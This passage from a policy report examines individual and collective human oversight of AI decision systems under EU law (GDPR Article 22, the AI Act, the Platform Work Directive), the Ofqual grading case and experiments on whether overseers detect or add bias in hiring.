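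Drafts in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, have treated Article 22 differently. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject", but its preamble still stated that a controller may automate a decision that a person could take.

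That was a working draft. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the EU institutions can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Citing the news site netzpolitik.org, Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for this and adds that every line could still change. Employees may have particular reason to follow the talks, because a study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken their data protection rights, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

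### Taking part in the decision or correcting it

Article 22 seems to assume that people are safer when a person takes part in the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, question this. They call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them.

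If the ranking tool sends a rejection only after a recruiter clicks "approve", the recruiter's role is constitutive, even if the click takes half a second. The role is corrective if the tool sends each rejection after 24 hours unless the recruiter stops it.

Baum and Laux use "human-in-the-loop" for the constitutive role and "human-on-the-loop" for the corrective one. Under the European expert group's 2019 definitions, however, a person is in the loop if they can intervene in every decision. The recruiter with 24 hours to stop each rejection would be in the loop for the expert group but on the loop for Baum and Laux. Their distinction is easier to apply because it depends on what happens if the recruiter does nothing.

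The recruiter can stop a rejection before it goes out, study last month's rejections and have the tool adjusted, or set limits for the tool in advance. Only the first method corrects a particular decision in time. The other two change how the process treats applicants in general.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, depends only on whether a person was involved in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires people prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. Well-run monitoring under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than having a person merely approve each of the software's outputs.

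The argument is conceptual and presents no new data. It also compares good monitoring with bad decision-making, so monitoring is bound to look better. Under the Working Party's guidelines, token human involvement does not satisfy Article 22, so the fairer comparison is between a recruiter who considers each case properly and one who monitors properly.

Monitoring might still do better, mainly because time is limited. Suppose a recruiter has 40 hours for 2,000 applications, 100 of which the tool has wrongly rejected. The recruiter could spend 72 seconds on each application, or 12 minutes on each of 200. Suppose also that a quick look catches 15% of the errors in the applications reviewed, and a careful look catches 80%.

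| How the recruiter spends 40 hours | Errors among the files examined | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| A quick look at all 2,000 | 100 | 15 |
| A careful look at 200 chosen at random | About 10 | About 8 |
| A careful look at 200 chosen because of good warning signs | 40 | 32 |

On these figures, monitoring is better only if the 200 files contain at least 19 of the 100 errors. Baum and Laux may well be right where a system gives reliable warnings, but a recruiter who doesn't know which files to check would do better to glance at every file.

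Monitoring is also harder than it seems. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which found that automation can make the remaining human task more demanding while giving people less practice at it. Someone who only watches has to stay alert without the engagement of making decisions. Long use of a system can also change a person's judgement. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive care doctor who has learned to assess danger the way the warning system does, and so is less able to notice what it misses.

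A recruiter who must approve every decision is part of the process and may lack the distance to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest that someone more independent than the recruiter should then oversee the overall pattern of decisions.

Article 22 gives the applicant rights that she can enforce against the employer in court, while Article 14 imposes a design duty on the vendor. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, but she cannot use Article 14 to demand that a person reconsider her application.

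Monitoring the system well does not exempt the employer from Article 22 either. If the tool sends rejections by default and the recruiter examines 200 of 2,000 applications, nobody has considered the other 1,800. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening does not change the output. Any rejection among those 1,800 is therefore probably a solely automated decision, and the employer would need one of the three exceptions. If it relied on contract or consent, it would also have to have a person review any rejection that an applicant challenged.

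## What is collective or public oversight, and who exercises it?

In collective oversight, regulators, courts, equality bodies, workers' representatives or members of the public examine an AI system as a whole, including its purpose, its rules and the pattern of its results. They can ask whether an employer should rank applicants with software at all, a question that may go unasked even if a person decides every case, as Article 22 of the GDPR often requires. European law lets many of them find out how a system works, but the power to stop one lies mainly with market surveillance authorities and courts.

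### How it differs from individual oversight

When an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, a collective overseer can ask why the employer ranks them, whether a career break should count against them, and whether the tool passes over women more often than men. A recruiter who checks whether the tool has judged one applicant correctly, or someone who monitors whether it is working as intended, takes its purpose for granted.

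Adding overseers does not make oversight collective or public. Under the AI Act, at least two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Under Recital 73, reproduced on euaiact.com, both may work for the same organisation, one may be the system's own operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. They check only whether the system has found the right person in a single match.

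Suppose such a system wrongly matches 30 out of 10,000 Black visitors to a building and 10 out of 10,000 white visitors. Two careful verifiers, or even ten, could reject all 40 false matches without noticing that the error rate is three times as high for Black visitors. Someone would have to sort the matches by group and compare the totals, and someone with authority over the system would have to decide whether the building should use it.

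A single judge who finds a company's scoring rule unlawful exercises collective oversight, because the decision concerns the rule and everyone it affects.

The technician who tracks fairness measures for an employer is a borderline case. Gaube and colleagues point out that this kind of oversight often uses data from days or weeks of decisions and aims to prevent future harm. In that respect it resembles collective oversight. But the employer assigns the technician, who normally has no say in what the tool is for, so the work is best classed as individual oversight that produces figures a collective overseer needs.

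Institutional and public oversight differ in where the overseers get their authority. A regulator has a legal mandate and can usually demand documents. Members of the public have an interest in the system, often because it affects them, but only the powers that a particular law gives them. A works council is a form of public oversight because it represents affected people, although some national laws give it considerable power. UNESCO's Recommendation calls for public oversight in paragraph 35 and for monitoring by "the relevant stakeholders" in paragraph 12. The examples for Article 8 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty are mostly institutional.

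### What outsiders can see and stop under EU law

The AI Act contains five forms of collective oversight or support for it, and equality law adds another.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, each assessing its own use | The planned use, the groups at risk and the safeguards | Their own project, if they choose to |
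| Notice to workers (Article 26(7)) | The employer informs workers and their representatives | That the employer will use the system | Nothing, unless another law gives them a say |
| EU database (Article 71) | Anyone can search the public part | Vendors' descriptions of their systems and public bodies' entries on their own use | Nothing directly |
| Market surveillance | National regulators | Documents, training and test data, and sometimes source code | The sale or use of a system |
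| Fundamental rights bodies (Article 77) | Bodies that each state lists, such as data protection authorities | Documents that the Act requires, and the results of tests they request | Nothing under Article 77 itself |
| Equality law | Equality bodies | Complaints and the findings of their own inquiries | Discriminatory practices, usually through a court |

Under Article 27, the deployer must carry out the impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom this could harm, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. Once the high-risk rules apply, a public employment agency with a ranking tool will have to do this, but a private employer with the same tool will not unless it provides a public service.

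The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. If the agency finds that the tool may harm older jobseekers, it must set out its countermeasures, but Article 27 does not forbid it to use the tool. According to Recital 96, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. UNESCO goes further in paragraph 50, stating that impact assessments should cover labour rights and the rights of marginalised people, and should facilitate citizen participation. Jobseekers may know things the agency does not, for example that many gaps in their CVs come from caring for relatives.

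Article 26(7), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It does not require employers to consult them. If the ranking tool is used only on outside applicants, none of the company's current workers is subject to it, so the employer could argue that it owes the works council no notice. The employer must notify applicants separately under Article 26(11), but they have no council to represent them and rarely meet one another.

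Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states protect workers more strongly than the Act does. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the works council's consent to its guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI helps to write them, and a conciliation board decides if the two disagree. The council could use this power to challenge the criteria in a ranking tool.

The EU database is more useful for checking on public bodies than on companies. Vendors must briefly describe what a system is for, what data it uses and how it works. Public bodies must also register their own use and include a summary of their impact assessment. A jobseeker could learn that an employment agency run by the state uses a particular tool, and what risks the agency expects. Private employers do not register their use, so an applicant to a private company could learn that the tool exists but not whether the company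 uses it. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only authorities can read.

Under Article 26(8), a public body may not use a system it finds missing from the database, but the vendor can lift this ban by registering the system.

Market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers under the Act. If the ranking tool breaks the rules, they can order the vendor or the employer to correct it, and can restrict it or take it off the market. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to them, so a trade union could complain even if the tool had never ranked one of its members. The authority has to take complaints into account, but the union has no right to a particular outcome.

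Many of these authorities know more about product safety than about discrimination, and the bodies listed under Article 77 can make up for this. If the documents do not show whether a system has violated fundamental rights, such a body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body might ask for the ranking tool to score the same 500 CVs twice, once with men's names and once with women's. If the scores changed, the body would have evidence that no single applicant could have produced.

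*European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) advises equality bodies on how to use these powers together. The guidelines focus on the public sector and were published by the Council of Europe, but they express Shrishak and Pénicaud's own views. An equality body could find a system in the database, open an inquiry, request the documents under Article 77, and then support a complaint or go to court. Two EU directives from 2024 set minimum standards for the independence, resources and powers of equality bodies, which should help them do this.

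Shrishak and Pénicaud expect some organisations to claim that their software is too simple to count as AI. They urge equality bodies to reject narrow readings of the definition of AI and to treat features such as adaptiveness as optional. They also point out that the Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, so an equality body cannot use it to question a tool that a vendor is still developing. Their advice is based on legal analysis, an earlier report and five interviews, and it concerns provisions that hardly anyone has tried to use yet.

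### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) gives workers' representatives a larger role than the AI Act does. It covers only digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise work such as driving, delivery or cleaning. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

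Article 10 of the directive combines individual and collective oversight. For individual oversight, a platform must have enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee its automated systems and override their decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Article 26(2) of the AI Act contains no such protection, although fear of the consequences is one reason operators do not override a system. The directive also allows only a human to decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

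At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, "with the involvement of workers' representatives". If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a violation of a worker's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. The platform must send information about the evaluation to the workers' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask for it.

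Suppose a delivery platform has suspended 60 of its 2,000 male couriers (3%) and 30 of its 500 female couriers (6%) since the last evaluation. A manager approved each suspension after looking at the courier's record of refused orders, and each one seemed justified. The next evaluation would show that women were suspended at twice the rate of men, and the representatives might know why. Perhaps women refuse more orders late at night in districts where they feel unsafe, and the app counts every refusal against them.

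The directive does not define "involvement". It could mean that representatives help choose what to measure, or only that the platform presents its findings to them at a meeting. The platform still carries out the evaluation and decides on the remedy. Because evaluations can be two years apart, a harmful change made just after one could affect couriers until the next, unless someone notices it earlier.

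Other articles partly make up for this delay by involving workers' representatives sooner:

- Under Article 8, the platform must seek the views of workers and their representatives when it assesses the system's effects on data protection, and must give workers' representatives the assessment.
- Under Article 9, it must tell workers' representatives, before it uses a system, what the main criteria are and how much weight each has.
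- Under Article 13, it must inform and consult them on decisions likely to introduce such a system or change its use substantially. They can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay if the cost is proportionate.

With this information, a representative could object to penalties for refused orders before any courier lost an account. The platform would have to hear the objection but could still introduce the penalties.

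Checking for equal treatment may be hard. Article 7 prohibits platforms from using their automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, disability or religion, among other things. This protects couriers from intrusive profiling but removes one way to compare how the app treats ethnic groups. The platform would probably need data that couriers had volunteered for the purpose. The ban does not mention sex, so comparing the treatment of men and women is easier.

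Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any individual decision that an automated system has taken or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker, or a representative acting for them, can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those said they were later cleared. These figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, but they suggest that reviews would find many mistakes.

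If a decision has violated a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, including, if appropriate, changing the system or ending its use. One courier's complaint can therefore lead to a change for all couriers, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not expressly require.

The time limits in Article 11 are poorly aligned. The platform has two weeks to reply after it receives a request, but two weeks to correct a decision after it adopts that decision. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 12 March, the reply is due by 26 March but, on a literal reading, the correction was due by 15 March. National legislators will have to resolve this.

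Self-employed workers have fewer oversight rights than employees. Their representatives can receive information about the two-yearly evaluation, but under Article 15 they have no right to take part in it or to be consulted on new systems. Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online platforms, because that regulation has its own complaint procedure. A courier's rights therefore depend partly on her employment status. The directive presumes that she is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

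Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Workers' representatives can also take part in court proceedings to enforce the directive.

A case from Bologna shows why collective oversight matters. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that trade unions took Deliveroo to court there, and in 2020 the court ruled that the company's system had unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work by reducing their access to later shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. A manager who checked one courier's score would probably have found it correct, because the fault lay in the rule that treated all absences alike.

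### National law after the deadline

Most couriers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive.

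Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, not including Lithuania. By their count, eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. A month earlier, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had called on the government to present a draft in time. France's labour minister had said that France would be late. The Finnish government submitted its bill on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026).

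The new laws already differ in emphasis. Slovakia's requires platforms to report the number of their workers, and their incomes and hours, to the national labour inspectorate (Teraz.sk, *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon*, 2026), which strengthens institutional oversight. Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026) mainly describes how Estonia's law benefits individual workers, who get an explanation of how automated decisions affect them and more opportunity to contest those decisions.

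On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines put pressure on governments but do not compensate the couriers.

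If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a courier there generally cannot enforce it against a private platform, because directives bind states. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot create a requirement for an evaluation every two years. Stawiska also reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid reason for reducing workers' protection.

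The GDPR applies across the EU. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Regulators can therefore already punish a platform severely after the fact, but the GDPR gives them a weaker basis for securing drivers a regular say in how the system evaluates them.

### Ofqual and three proposals for reform

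England's 2020 grading algorithm failed despite outside scrutiny. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual, the exams regulator, standardised grades partly using each school's past results. The EDPS notes that this disproportionately affected disadvantaged students. One cause was that Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades in small classes, where its statistics were less reliable. Those grades tended to be generous, and private schools have more small classes. Someone checking a single student's result against the formula would have found nothing wrong.

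Ofqual had consulted the public and received more than 12,000 responses. Its external advisory group had no power over the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but, according to the EDPS, was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The government abandoned the calculated grades amid public protests on 17 August 2020, four days after students received their A-level results. Public oversight eventually stopped the algorithm, but some students had already lost university places.

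Three scholars have proposed better arrangements. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2018), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argues that human-in-the-loop oversight works for narrow tasks with an agreed goal, but that people disagree about the goal when a system affects a whole society. Ofqual wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, while a strong student at a weak school wanted a grade that reflected her own work. Rahwan describes "society in the loop" as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. Society must first agree on which values the system should balance and who should bear the burdens, and people must then be able to check whether the system follows that agreement.

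This explains why a better-trained overseer would not have solved Ofqual's problem. It leaves open who speaks for society when parents, universities and students disagree, and Rahwan accepts that it is hard to turn public values into instructions for a machine.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, offers a procedure. After reviewing 41 policies, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green would have government agencies go through two stages before they adopt an algorithm:

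1. The agency justifies using an algorithm for the decision at all, and shows evidence that any human oversight it plans will work.
2. The public reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it gets approval.

The first stage would have required Ofqual to defend its method in advance, including its treatment of small classes. The second would have given critics the power that the advisory group lacked. But Ofqual had only about five months between the cancellation of exams and results day, so it would have had to rush the review or find a simpler method. Green's proposal also covers only government, so a private employer would not need public approval for its ranking tool.

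Article 27 of the AI Act resembles a weak version of Green's first stage. The deployer describes its oversight measures but does not have to prove that they work, and nobody has to approve the result.

Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the possibility that overseers will fail through incompetence or bad incentives. Democracies have long dealt with this problem by limiting officials' power instead of relying on their good character. Laux draws six principles from that tradition: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer for what they do (in court if necessary), and work transparently.

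For the ranking tool, this could mean a panel of three people who serve for two years, publish their reasons and have no power over recruiters' pay. An applicant could challenge the panel's findings in court. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU law does too little to integrate human overseers into governance frameworks.

Green and Laux address different failures, so an institution could adopt both proposals. Green's review would help keep out a system that nobody should use. Laux's principles would help once a system is running, when the people who approved it may be reluctant to admit a mistake. There is no direct evidence that either proposal reduces harm from AI, though Laux can cite democracies' use of similar principles elsewhere.

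### Objections and replies

Consultation can make a system look legitimate without changing anything, as it did at Ofqual, and this is a good reason to give consultation consequences. A law could require the organisation to answer objections in writing, or to wait until an independent body has considered them, as German employers must when a works council refuses consent. An organisation can also commit to acting on evidence, as Amsterdam did in effect when it abandoned a welfare model after a trial. The two-yearly evaluation in the Platform Work Directive falls between these options, because a finding of high risk obliges the platform to act but lets it choose how.

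Overseers may also come to serve the interests of those they oversee. A regulator can grow dependent on information and future jobs from the companies it supervises. Workers' representatives can be too close to management. The European Union recognises this danger in the directive's preamble, which cites an international ban on employer-dominated workers' organisations. Limited terms of office, published reasons for decisions and the right of workers' representatives to choose their own expert help reduce these risks.

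Even honest representatives may not represent everyone. A works council answers to current employees, who might welcome a ranking tool that favours internal candidates over external applicants. An equality body has more reason to defend the external applicants. This is a reason to have several overseers with different loyalties, although having more of them makes oversight more expensive.

Cost is a serious objection to collective oversight for small organisations. A company with 20 employees cannot pay for a public review of every program it buys, and waiting for a review can harm people who would have benefited from a better system. However, collective oversight can save work. If 500 employers use the same ranking tool, one thorough examination may find a fault that each employer's recruiters would otherwise have to notice separately. Some local checks would still be necessary because applicants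 differ between employers. Lawmakers can also adjust the burden to the size of the organisation, as the directive does by making only larger platforms pay for experts.

The last objection is that shared oversight makes it unclear who is responsible. The vendor can say that the regulator had the documents, and the regulator can say that the works council raised no objection. The Platform Work Directive avoids much of this problem by including workers' representatives in the evaluation but requiring the platform alone to act on the findings.

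That solution works best when the representatives cannot block anything. If a works council can veto a system but approves it, the employer can fairly say that the council shares responsibility for the result. Lawmakers who want to give representatives more than a powerless consultation will therefore have to accept some blurring of responsibility, and should at least require a record of who approved what and on what evidence.

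## Can the people who oversee a system in use detect and correct its bias?

People who oversee an AI system in use can sometimes correct an unfair output, especially if they have information about the case that the system lacks. They are much less able to notice that the system treats one group worse than another, because that pattern appears only across many cases. In experiments, overseers have also accepted a system's biased outputs and added bias of their own. Yet the AI Act expects a lot of overseers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes them as responsible for detecting discriminatory outcomes as well as errors.

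### What one reviewer can see

Suppose again that a ranking tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women for interview. If a recruiter reviews 25 men and 25 women, the tool will select 7.5 men (25 × 0.30) and 6 women (25 × 0.24) on average, a gap of 1.5 people. The actual gap varies by chance. If the selections are independent, its standard error, which measures how far it typically differs from 1.5, is √(25 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 25 × 0.24 × 0.76), or about 3.1.

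The expected gap is about half its standard error, so roughly a quarter of recruiters in this position would see the tool select more women than men, and about one in nine would see equal numbers. Even if the tool selected men and women at the same rate of 27%, a gap of two or more people in either direction would appear in about six in ten batches. A recruiter who finds two more men than women on the shortlist has therefore learned almost nothing about the tool.

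If 40 recruiters each review a batch of this size and someone adds up the results, the expected gap between 1,000 men and 1,000 women is 60 people, with a standard error of about 20. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The recruiters could not have found the gap by reading each file more carefully, because careful reading improves only the judgement of that file.

The same arithmetic applies to Laux and Ruschemeier's example of ten women, ten men and a provider's 80% limit. A tool that selected both groups at the same 35% rate would breach that limit in about seven out of ten batches of this size, so an overseer who objected every time would mostly be objecting to differences caused by chance.

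Adding up the cases also reveals bias only between groups that someone has thought to record. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that large language models consistently preferred CVs they had generated to CVs from people or other models, even when the content was equally good. In the paper's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. An employer that totalled its results by sex and ethnic origin could miss this bias, because it would not normally know which model an applicant had used.

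### The Joint Research Centre experiment

A recruiter might do better if the screen showed the bias in every case. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, came close to testing this in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, published in 2024, describe an experiment in three steps:

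1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back.
2. The researchers used these results to train four random forests, models that combine many decision trees. For both hiring and lending, they built a "generic" AI and a "fair" one to predict who would be among the top 30%. Both used age, education, income and an interview score, but only the generic AI also used gender and nationality.
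3. Between June and August 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one.

Here, "fair" meant only that the models were not given gender or nationality. The researchers left both out after trying to correct for them together and failing to get satisfactory results for both. A model can still pick up traces of gender from other data, such as income. Leaving out gender and nationality also reduced the hiring model's accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%.

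The professionals saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The generic AI might show a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female". The researchers also warned its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Unlike the recruiter with 50 files, these professionals did not have to discover the bias themselves.

They followed neither AI closely. When the overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but found no difference.

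| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by gender | Favoured women | No clear bias | Moved towards men |
| Choices by nationality | Favoured Germans | Little change | Favoured Germans more strongly |
| Correct sums by the people hired, on average | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if the professionals had followed the advice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The result on gender is less certain than the result on nationality. In the 2024 paper, Gaudeul and colleagues write that the generic AI turned a bias against men into a bias against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which gives the detailed results of the full study, is more cautious. It reports that the AI's gender grades had only a marginal influence, that they reduced the bias against men overall, and that the reversal appeared among male professionals.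 On nationality, the generic AI's grades shifted choices towards Germans, while the fair AI left German professionals' bias against Italians unchanged.

### Why overseers passed on bias and added their own

The professionals treated the AI's advice as one consideration among several. They gave discriminatory advice about as much weight as fair advice, so part of the generic AI's bias reached their final choices. They ignored much of the advice, which reduced the effect of the bias, but they ignored good advice just as readily.

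The professionals also kept acting on their own preferences. Before the choices began, the researchers asked each of them which kinds of applicant they favoured. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The more strongly people had stated a preference for one gender or nationality, the more often they chose such applicants, whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or none. They would have had to discount the generic AI's advice in particular to block its bias, and set aside their own preferences to benefit fully from the fair AI.

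The economist T. A. Khan argues that unbiased advice can help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than a man. Her true score is 7 and his is 6. Without AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her. With accurate AI advice, the employer would see that she is only one point better and hire him. Gaudeul and colleagues tested this argument in their experiment and found no sign of the effect, since stated preferences had about the same influence with and without AI.

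The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. They rated the two kinds of AI as about equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each worked. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed its advice. An auditor who only asks recruiters whether they check a tool's output critically would therefore learn little about whether they do.

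In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave possible reasons. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. These attitudes fit the results, though interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common they are.

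The task differed from real recruitment in several ways. The professionals used six characteristics to predict how well strangers would add numbers. Without AI, their predictions were no better than random guesses. With only 12 pairs and no feedback, they had little chance to learn when the advice was good.

The researchers also paid the professionals only for their applicants' performance. On the averages above, following the generic AI in the hiring task would have raised a person's pay from about €6.00 to €6.85, while following the fair one would have raised it to about €6.20. They therefore had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice and none to resist it. Many employers create similar incentives, but the experiment does not show what overseers would do if preventing discrimination were their main job.

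### Experiments with newer AI

More recent research has examined advice resembling the output of the language models now common in recruitment. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in such models, summarises an experiment in which people chose evenly across racial groups without AI. When an AI favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. The experiment appears to come from *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, who simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were.

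The 90% is the top of a range, so it is not directly comparable with the 55% in the Joint Research Centre experiment. The candidates in the 2025 study were also similar in quality, which gave people little reason to disagree with the AI. In the earlier experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so people could rely on those differences instead of the AI. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, but people did not filter out the bias in either experiment.

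In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people matched written biographies to occupations with help from different models. Some models reduced the bias in people's final choices and others increased it. An employer therefore cannot tell how biased its recruiters' decisions will be by testing only the tool.

### Measuring whether people can detect unfairness

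These experiments mostly measure what people chose, which depends both on how well they can tell unfair outputs from fair ones and on how willing they are to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone detects errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report one given the evidence they perceive.

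Suppose two recruiters each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are unfair.

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair outputs flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Fair outputs wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 225 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Evidence threshold (c) | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For recruiter A, d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. The threshold is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a higher value means the person requires more evidence before objecting.

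Recruiter B catches 20 more unfair outputs than recruiter A only by objecting more readily, and is no better at telling unfair outputs from fair ones. A warning about automation bias might make recruiter A behave like recruiter B. The employer could then mistake the extra overrides for better judgement, although recruiter A would also be flagging 135 more fair outputs. To raise sensitivity, the employer would have to improve recruiters' evidence or their skill in using it.

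Langer and colleagues point out that unfairness is harder to study in this way than inaccuracy, because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. A tool that selects 30% of men and 24% of women may still pass over the same share of qualified people in each group. A recruiter who objected to it would then be right if fairness means equal selection rates but wrong if it means equal error rates, so nobody can calculate the recruiter's sensitivity without an agreed standard.

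Gaube and colleagues use the same theory to explain why monitoring fails. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong, and may miss them because of poor attention, motivation or training. Even an alert, motivated and well-trained recruiter may find no cue to a disparity between groups when looking at one file.

The design of the software can also change how much evidence people demand without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with "hypothesis-driven" AI, which helps people weigh possible answers. It found that the design could shift this threshold even when people's overall performance looked the same, and that expertise did not prevent this. ("Bias" in the title means this shift, not unfair treatment of a group.) An employer that compared two recruitment tools only by recruiters' accuracy could therefore miss a difference in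 the kinds of mistakes recruiters made with each tool.

### When overseers reduce bias

The threshold can also depend on whose case it is. In research that Gaudeul and colleagues review, people often give advice more weight when it confirms what they already believe. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found this among police officers, who were more likely to follow an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. If recruiters do the same, they will question a low score for a candidate they expected to do well and accept one for a candidate they didn't.

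Selective adherence is not inevitable, though. In one Dutch experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. They did not find this when they repeated the test with civil servants, shortly after a scandal over discriminatory checks on families claiming childcare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Similarly, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that only people who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI.

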